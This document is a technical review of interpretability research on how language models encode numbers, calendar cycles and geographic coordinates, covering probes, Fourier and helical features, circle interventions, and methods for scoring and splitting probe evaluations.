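A precise representation of numbers can appear imprecise if the probe is designed for a different kind of encoding. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared four probes on the starting vectors for 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. One probe predicts the number's value along a single direction, and another predicts its logarithm in the same way. The other two compare each vector with a fixed encoding of every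 integer, one using binary digits and the other using sine and cosine waves. The researchers tested each probe on numbers left out of its training and counted a prediction as correct only if it gave the exact integer.

The probe with waves was nearly perfect for almost every model and consistently beat the others. All the probes scored zero on random or shuffled vectors. The wave probe's accuracy is compatible with digit codes, because a wave that repeats every ten integers distinguishes the units digits. It also fits *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which found that many kinds of language model and classical word vectors learn number features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 integers.

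Kadlčík and colleagues' result shows that a single direction isn't precise enough to identify each integer. They take this to contradict a linear encoding, but a direction that gives the size to within a few per cent would fail the same test. Waves aren't necessary for arithmetic either, since the probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, which gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

Some arithmetic errors seem to start in these vectors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so about 0.4% of them contained a 4, but 4.6% of the errors involved a misread number. Adjusting the four vectors to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. Most of this model's mistakes must have other causes.

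### Evidence for a logarithmic scale

The studies that find logarithmic spacing mostly analyse hidden states without fitting a probe to number labels. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected the hidden states for groups of numbers near successive powers of ten onto the first principal component. They then estimated a growth factor, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the gap before it. The factor is 10 if the spacing follows the raw values, 1 if it is logarithmic, and below 1 if the compression is stronger than logarithmic. For comparison, they also used partial least squares, which uses the raw numbers as labels to choose the projection.

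| Model | Growth factor, first principal component | Growth factor, projection fitted to raw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In every model, the projection fitted to raw numbers stretches the large values further apart. This is consistent with AlQuabeh and colleagues' explanation that the labels distort the spacing, although the two columns come from different layers and the 14.87 for Mistral is very uncertain. The value for Llama-3.1-8B in the first column means little, because the numbers are barely in order along that component.

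Length is a serious rival explanation. The number of digits is roughly the logarithm of the number, so a component that tracked only length would also look logarithmic. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of matching lengths and found that one component explained much less of the variation among them than among numbers (24% versus 60% in Llama-2-7B). In Pythia, however, the component ordered the letter strings by length almost as well as it ordered the numbers, with nearly the same growth factor.

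Cacioli tried to separate a number's size from its length in digits. He put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences and measured the distances between their hidden states in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Differences in logarithm predicted these distances better than differences in value in each of the 16 layers in the second half of both models. In the best layers of Llama, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variance, compared with 14% to 32% for differences in value. In a direct comparison, logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance and digit count for 8% to 15%. The number of tokens can't explain the result in Llama either, since 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in that model.

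This rules out length as the main explanation but hardly tests the digit-wise account. All 26 numbers except 15 and 150 have only one nonzero digit, as in 7, 40 or 300. The set contains no pair like 399 and 400, which are close in size but differ in every digit, so that similarity in size and similarity in digits would predict opposite results.

The models' behaviour only partly supports the logarithmic account. Cacioli asked them which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other, as a logarithmic scale predicts. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference. Shifting Llama's hidden states along a magnitude direction in layer 5 changed the probability of its answers by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions.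 In layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. The direction is uncertain because Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

A logarithmic scale would suit the text these models learn from. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that integers become rarer as they get larger, roughly following a power law. Theories of efficient coding in neuroscience predict that a system with limited capacity will then represent small numbers more precisely, as a logarithmic scale does. The evidence is only a correlation, since he didn't train a model on text with different number frequencies.

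The logarithmic and digit-wise findings can both be right. First principal components and distances between hidden states reflect the directions in which the hidden states for different numbers vary most, whereas a digit probe can use directions that contribute little to those distances. A model could represent both a number's approximate size on a logarithmic scale and its exact digits.

### Numbers as values and as strings

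Similarity judgements also suggest that models represent a number as a mixture of magnitude and string. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with their edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1.

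On average, the two measures together explained 73% of the variance in the ratings. The logarithmic difference alone explained 61%, and the edit distance alone explained 21%. When the plain difference replaced the logarithmic difference, the two measures together explained only 57%, so these ratings fit a logarithmic scale better than a linear one.

Calling 100 and 200 similar isn't necessarily a mistake, because the numbers in the question could be read as quantities or strings. Marjieh and colleagues therefore repeated the question with each number marked as an integer, using int(). The share of variance explained by edit distance alone fell to 16%, and it rose to 31% when the numbers were marked as strings, using str(). Context therefore changes how much spelling matters, but spelling still has an effect when the numbers are marked as integers. Unfamiliar notation can also increase the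 effect of spelling. For the larger Llama-3.1 model, edit distance alone explained 11% of the variance for ordinary numerals and 37% for numbers in base 4.

The researchers also built choices in which size and spelling conflict. If the target is 331, 357 is closer in value, but 231 differs by only one digit. They report that a bias towards spelling can lead models to the wrong answer in these cases.

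The vectors that embedding models return for whole texts may depend on spelling even more. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares random integers with random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000 and concludes that these models, even large and recent ones, may largely treat numbers as text. The test is demanding because the decimals have five places, so two numbers can be close in value but have little in common as strings, as with 412.73915 and 413.

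### Digits and number words

Number words help separate size from spelling, because "22" and "twenty-two" have the same value and no characters in common. Levy and Geva applied the digit probes they had fitted to numerals in Llama 3 8B to the words from "zero" to "fifty", without further training. Accuracy peaked at 68.6%, at layer 14. The same probes already read numerals accurately at layer 3, so the model seems to need more layers to convert words into a shared form, and the conversion is incomplete. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a related conversion in Llama-3.1-8B, which works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 before it reaches February.

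Older models handled words for small numbers much better than words for large ones. Wallace and colleagues found that probes could read the values of number words below 100, but a question-answering system did worse when they replaced the numerals in its texts with words. On questions about the largest or smallest item, its score fell from 67.7 to 63.8 out of 100 when they replaced numbers up to 20, and to 46.1 when they replaced those from 21 to 100. One likely reason is that most number words in its training texts stood for small numbers.

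Units create a similar problem. Cacioli found that the hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are further apart than those for different durations in the same unit. Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when asked which of two durations was longer. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with every duration in seconds but did not, so the models may have failed at converting the units rather than at comparing the sizes.

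## Do weekdays, months and numbers lie on circles, and does the model compute with them?

A probe with a single output can't represent the week faithfully, because the week has no beginning or end. Suppose each step from one day to the next raises the output by the same amount, c. Seven steps lead back to the same day, so 7c must be zero, and all seven days get the same value.

Two outputs solve this. With Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, day α gets the point

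circle(α) = ( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

These points lie about 51° apart on a circle of radius 1. All neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are 0.87 apart, while days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Both coordinates are needed to identify a day, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. Counting forward from any day is a rotation around the circle, so "three days later" is always a turn of 154°.

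A circular probe is a linear probe fitted to both coordinates. The researcher converts its two predictions into an angle and picks the day with the nearest angle. For example, if the probe predicts (−0.2, 0.8), the angle is 104°, and the nearest day is Wednesday, at 103°. The predicted point lies inside the circle, but only its angle determines the day.

A good fit is weak evidence by itself because, with only seven days and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe could usually fit a circle with the days in scrambled order just as well.

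### Finding circles without labels

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore searched for circles with a method that doesn't use the order of the days. The team, which included Gurnee and Tegmark, wanted to test the common assumption that language models represent every concept along a single direction, so they looked for features that need at least two dimensions and don't split into simpler parts. A two-dimensional feature splits if its coordinates vary independently, and the team suggests latitude and longitude as a possible example. A circle doesn't split, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

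Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises the use of extra vectors, so an autoencoder tends to learn many vectors that point in different directions within a circle's plane, rather than two that would both be needed to rebuild most points. These vectors resemble each other, so the researchers grouped the dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result.

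In GPT-2, three of the groups showed weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The circles mostly appear in the second and third components. The first component reflects how strongly the group is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Two statistical tests of whether a feature splits into simpler parts ranked GPT-2's weekday group 9th out of 1,000, its month group 28th and its year group 15th. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know why.

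### Changing the day on the circle

Text statistics alone can produce circles like these. To test whether models use them, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired each weekday with durations of one to seven days, for 49 prompts, and each month with durations of one to twelve months, for 144. The table shows the number of correct answers.

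| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at arithmetic with either, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it. The two larger models answer many calendar questions correctly but fail at the same arithmetic in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

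Engels and colleagues then intervened on the larger models. They fitted a circular probe to the first five principal components of the hidden states at the day or month token. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the hidden state to Thursday's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the probe's plane with its average over all prompts. Without the averaging, other parts of the hidden state could still identify the original day. In the early layers, this intervention shifted the answer almost as much as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about Thursday. Its effect faded around layers 15 to 17 in Mistral, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

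In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle in the plane that the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one in a plane fitted to labelled days, so the result doesn't depend on that fitting. The autoencoder's circle also worked when Engels and colleagues moved it to layer 6, where the ordinary circular probe from layer 8 had no effect.

These experiments show that two dimensions are enough for the later layers to identify the day named in a prompt. They don't show how the model adds the duration, because the intervention would affect both a model that calculates by rotating around the circle and one that uses the seven positions as labels and calculates in some other way.

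### Numbers on several circles at once

Some properties of numbers repeat as you count up, such as whether they are even or odd, although the numbers themselves don't wrap around. Levy and Geva's digit probes used a periodic code of this kind, with the ten digits placed on a circle. Researchers look for other periodic codes with Fourier analysis, which writes a list of values as a sum of waves. The list contains the values that one dimension of the model's representation takes for 0, 1, 2 and so on. A strong wave of period 10 means that the dimension's value rises and falls every ten numbers.

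In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL after further training on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They measured how much each part of each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, and broke these effects into waves across the numbers. Slow waves raised the scores of all numbers close to the correct sum, 108. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers that share a property with 108, such as being even or ending in 8. Only numbers that are close to 108 and end in 8 get a high score from both.

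To test this account, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of different parts of the model. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Part of the model | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

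The model's mistakes also fit this account. With the slow waves removed from its MLPs, the model still got the units digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. With the fast waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6.

The fast waves come from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on addition, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained the same way. It reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it the starting vectors of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

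### The helix

A periodic code can't tell 4 from 14 if its longest period is 10, so a model needs something else to represent overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula that combines both. For a number a, they model the hidden state as C times the following list, where C is a table of fitted weights:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

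With one period, the points would form a helix, moving around a circle while advancing along a line. Four periods give each number a position on four circles and one line, or nine values in all (two per circle and one for the line). Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the three short periods based on Fourier analysis. They chose the fourth, 100, partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

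The circle of period 100 gives a number's approximate size. It could in principle identify every number from 0 to 99 by itself, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would confuse them. The shorter periods separate these neighbours more widely, by 36° on the circle of period 10, 72° on that of period 5, and 180° on that of period 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula on sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the formula's version of the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the real hidden state for the right number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21. Nine principal components of the real state raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms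 raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

The circles without the line scored 6.83, so the line adds little. This is not very surprising, because the circle of period 100 already carries the approximate size of any number below 100. The result doesn't show that models lack a linear or logarithmic direction for larger numbers. The helix also did worse than the nine principal components when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve x − a = 0, so the formula is missing some of the structure that the model uses in those tasks.

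A model can add two numbers on circles by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-value helix for a + b captured the relevant part of the last hidden state better than 27 principal components did.

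The main gap in this account is how the MLPs build the helix for a + b. The natural candidate is the identity cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find this calculation in the model. They also note that the evidence for this helix is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and that a model could combine the Clock algorithm with other methods.

### A periodic pattern is not always a usable code

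Fourier analysis can find a strong period in vectors that barely distinguish the numbers. Fu and colleagues found clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a count of how often each number occurs in a text collection. They then trained several kinds of network on the same text. They fitted linear probes to the starting vectors of 0 to 999 to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100.

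A Transformer scored 85 on remainders after division by 10, which are the units digits. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored close to 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. This can happen because a peak depends on the averages of the ten groups of numbers. If numbers with the same units digit also differ widely from each other, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at a period is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

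Even in the Transformer, accuracy on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 was close to chance. The periods seem to follow the numeral system, since models trained only on addition in base 15 developed codes for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. This is a difficulty for the idea that models calculate with the calendar circles. Turning the weekday circle by "four days" requires four as a fraction of seven, and turning the month circle requires a fraction of twelve, but the usual number codes don't have a period of 7 or 12.

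### Six months after August

A model could work out "six months after August" in two ways. It could place the months on a circle, with January at 30° and each later month another 30° along, which puts August at 240°. Adding 180° for six months gives 420°, the same position as 60°, which is February. Or it could treat August as month 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, which is also February. The two methods have different intermediate steps but give the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used.

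| Question | Turning a circle | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after August | 240° + 180° = 420°, the same as 60° | 8 + 6 = 14, later converted to 2 |
| One month after January | 30° + 30° = 60° | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A model that rotates around a circle reaches the same state for both questions, whereas one that adds first gets an intermediate sum of 14 for one question and 2 for the other.

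Feucht and colleagues looked for this difference in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a search for a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in which swapping the contents between two prompts changes the answer as if a particular quantity had changed. Up to the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month at the last token gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the result worked instead. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition, so the calculation seems to happen at the same point in all four tasks.

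The decisive test moves a result from one kind of task to another. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August). Across the month prompts, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Results of 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. Conversely, moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February.

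Some wrong answers fit the same account. Llama answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but the transferred result was often the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions it got wrong, 63% of the transfers produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly and made its error when converting the sum back to a month.

In Llama, a circular probe finds the circle at the token for the starting month in most layers. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the probe finds no reliable circle for the result until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the starting day or month. The model can read the starting month from the circle and later represent the answer on one, without rotating the circle to calculate the answer.

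The model does use circles for the addition itself, but with the periods of ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues fitted Fourier probes to plain addition and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With the same probes, they could steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, but only by making the change ten times as strong as the code's normal size. They traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

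These neurons also suggest how a model might fill the gap in the Clock algorithm. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting point and the other from the duration. Such neurons could form products like cos a · cos b, but their activity doesn't prove that they follow the trigonometric identity.

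All of this evidence comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't study questions such as "four months before July", and they don't explain how the model turns 14 into February. Small networks trained only on modular addition do calculate by turning circles, so the result describes how Llama learned to solve these tasks and doesn't show that language models in general can't calculate that way.

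### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues suspected that the positions between weekdays on the circle might also have meaning. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the hidden states at layer 30 onto the plane of the weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next one, as if the circle represented time continuously.

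Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of evidence for a continuous ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the hidden states for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

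Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the hidden state from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the ring from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs also stayed closer to the curve of normal outputs on the ring, with an average distance for weekdays of 0.34, compared with 0.93 on the straight line.

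The experiment shows that the order of the days around the ring matters for the output. It provides weaker evidence about the positions between neighbouring days, because both curves are interpolated through seven averages. A halfway point on the hidden-state curve leads to an output near the halfway point of the output curve, but the comparison doesn't show that ordinary text ever puts the model in either state.

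Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the intermediate positions directly. They built the ring in the same way but intervened much earlier, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the later hidden states and the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between weekdays. They also measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the hidden state at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday. These regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

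Earlier studies found that the hidden states a model normally produces often lie in regions where small changes have little effect. The seven minima therefore look like seven separate normal states, with states the model doesn't normally produce between them. This inference is the least secure part of the study, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal states. The scores of the weekday names also cause part of the pattern, though a weaker version remains when those scores are excluded.

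Gupta and colleagues tested clock times more directly, combining 22 of them with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Like Engels and colleagues, they found that early times shifted the hidden state towards the previous day and late times towards the next. However, the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously, a time close to midnight should lie almost half a step, or roughly 22° to 30°, from the centre of its day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those the clock times caused.

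Clock time has a direction in the hidden states, but it is almost at right angles to the plane of the ring. To test which of the two the model uses, Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed the hidden state at the weekday. Moving it along the ring, up to halfway towards the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the part of the early–late direction outside the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The shift that Engels and colleagues saw is real, but the model doesn't seem to use it to represent the time, which undermines the continuous reading of the original time-of-day result.

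The positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the hidden states moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring but stayed aligned with one of the two days rather than gathering between them.

In almost 33,000 short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, the hidden states for each day were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, enough to hide the gaps between days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which moves all seven days together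 without turning the ring.

The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues observed is compatible with this. They intervened at layer 28 of 32, leaving only a few layers to turn the hidden state into probabilities, so a mixture of two answers produces a mixture of their probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of prompt but intervened at layer 2, the output changed in steps. The later layers seem to move intermediate states towards one day or another.

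Weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate states, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a model to represent. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for future work. Numbers are harder to judge. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out when they fitted the helix still fell in the right places along it, between the fitted numbers. But those were whole numbers with their own tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the model treats a position halfway between 14 and 15 as 14.5.

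## How should a probe for coordinates or dates be scored and split?

Longitude wraps around at ±180°, but most studies have the probe predict it as a plain number between −180 and 180. The measured error can therefore exceed 180°, the largest possible separation between two meridians. When Barenholtz left Oceania out of a Pythia probe's training set, the median longitude error was 181.0°.

### A flat map or a globe

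A probe can predict the x, y and z coordinates of a point on a globe, as in *There is a globe in your LLM*. This removes the jump in longitude at 180° and makes a one-kilometre error count the same everywhere.

The predicted point need not lie on the Earth's surface. Ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average of the training labels, which is somewhere inside the globe. With r as the distance of the predicted point from the centre, ordinary coordinates follow from

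latitude = arcsin(z / r), longitude = atan2(y, x)

where atan2 gives the angle of the point (x, y) around the full circle. The post's average straight-line error of 535 miles includes any error in depth. The Earth's curvature hardly matters at this scale, since the route along the surface is less than a mile longer.

The choice of label matters most when the test leaves out a whole continent.

### Scores that disagree

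R² squares the errors, so one miss of 10,000 km counts as much as a hundred misses of 1,000 km. Two probes can therefore have the same R² but very different typical errors. In Barenholtz's comparison, a probe on static entity vectors had an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates, and a probe on Pythia-2.8B had 0.77 and 0.81. The median error was 2,448 km for the entity vectors and 1,192 km for Pythia. The Pythia probe is usually much closer, but it must make enough very large errors to cancel that advantage in R².

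Kilometres are easier to interpret, as long as they follow the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, the distance is

6,371 km · arccos( sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂) )

The great-circle distance formula uses the cosine of the longitude difference, so it treats longitudes of 179° and −179° as two degrees apart. It therefore measures error correctly even for a probe that predicts latitude and longitude as flat-map coordinates. The median error doesn't show how large the errors are in the worse half of the predictions, so it needs a second figure alongside it, such as the 90th-percentile error.

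A rank correlation much higher than R² suggests that the probe has the order right but the offset or spacing wrong.

Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error is the share of predictions that land closer to a place than its own prediction does, so it adjusts for how crowded a region is. A probe that misses Brussels by 500 km will probably get a higher error than one that misses Reykjavik by 500 km, because the predictions for many Belgian, Dutch, French and German places will be closer to Brussels. But the measure changes with the list of places, so adding more British railway stations would raise the error for places in Britain. Taken literally, it also gives a perfect score of 0 to a probe that puts every place at the same point, because no prediction is then closer than any other. It should therefore appear alongside an error in kilometres.

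### Why random splits flatter a probe

Geographic data points depend on each other more strongly the closer they are. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2017) describes how this spatial autocorrelation makes ordinary cross-validation overestimate a model's performance. Coordinates are an extreme case, since neighbouring places have similar latitudes by definition.

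A random split of the world list puts about 32,000 places in the training set. If they were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be one for every 4,700 km², the area of a square less than 70 km wide. Most test places therefore have a training place nearby, and a probe can do well by detecting which training names a new name resembles.

The usual measure of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's I. For n places with values xᵢ and average x̄, it is

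I = (n / Σ wᵢⱼ) · Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Neighbours on the same side of the average push I up, and neighbours on opposite sides push it down. Four towns along a road with values 1, 1, 0, 0 give I = 0.33, while the values 1, 0, 1, 0 give −1. With many places and no spatial pattern, I is close to 0.

De Sabbata and colleagues calculated Moran's I for the activations of Mistral-7B on about 20,000 place names in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. Of the 12,288 neurons they examined in three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3. Part of this spatial clustering comes from the prompts, which added a region to each name, as in "Belfast, Northern Ireland". The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens, including the region's, so neighbouring places often shared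 some input. But the prompts can't explain everything, because one neuron's values rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the Italian prompts named only provinces.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and found that only 67 of its 32,768 features (0.2%) passed the same threshold. They read this as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse. However, 99.53% of the features never responded to any place name. Of the roughly 154 that did, over 40% were spatially patterned.

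Moran's I can show that neighbouring places have similar hidden states, but determining whether the similarity comes from location or from a shared country, language or prompt requires a different split.

### How far apart should training and test places be?

Ecologists face the same problem when they predict vegetation or soil from satellite data, and the choice of split can change their results substantially. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews the debate. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) includes a case study of forest biomass in central Africa, where R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method. For a global map of nematodes, another team found an R² of 0.46 with random cross-validation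 and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation.

Spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of territory. Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 against using it to estimate a map's accuracy. If the training points cover the area evenly, holding out blocks creates gaps that the finished map doesn't have, so the estimated error is too high. They also found that random splits greatly overstate accuracy when the training points are clustered.

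Linnenbrink and colleagues resolve the dispute by basing the split on what the predictions are for. For mapping, they recommend test places that are as far from the training places as the places to be mapped will be. This advice doesn't transfer directly to probing, because a probe is used to explain the language model, not to fill in missing coordinates. They say that modelling for explanation probably needs tests that force extrapolation, such as block splits. Random splits remain useful for finding out whether the information is present at all.

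Block size is a compromise, since very large blocks can understate predictive power, as *Autocart* (2021) warns. In the simulations of *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), estimates were best when the centre of the test area lay 25% to 41% of the grid's width from the training data. The outcome was autocorrelated over about 25% of the width, so the best separation was roughly the distance over which outcomes were correlated. For place names, this distance is probably at least the size of a country, since a country's towns share a language and institutions.

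The researcher should also use blocks when choosing the ridge penalty λ. Leave-one-out selection picks the λ that works best when near neighbours remain in the training set, and that penalty may be too weak for predicting a distant region. *CartoVec* (2026), which tests vectors that describe locations, avoids this problem by dividing the map into tiles and holding out whole tiles for both validation and testing. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out even for their block tests, as did Barenholtz.

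### What a country label achieves

Barenholtz measured how well a probe could score by knowing only each place's country. He built an oracle that is given each test place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B reaches 0.88, so a probe that identified only the country, and sometimes wrongly, could score as high.

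Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all predicted differences between places in the same country, but raised R² to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The predictions' errors therefore outweigh any real detail they contain about position within a country.

For dates, R² is even less sensitive to fine detail. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole list of historical figures. Differences within centuries therefore make up only about 0.4% of the variance, and a predictor given only the correct century scores 1.00 after rounding. A label with three values (before 500, 500 to 1400 and after 1400) scores 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

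The spelling of a name is another shortcut. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve. He counted sequences of two to four characters in each place name and used them to predict coordinates. This gave an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York. The share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is

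U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

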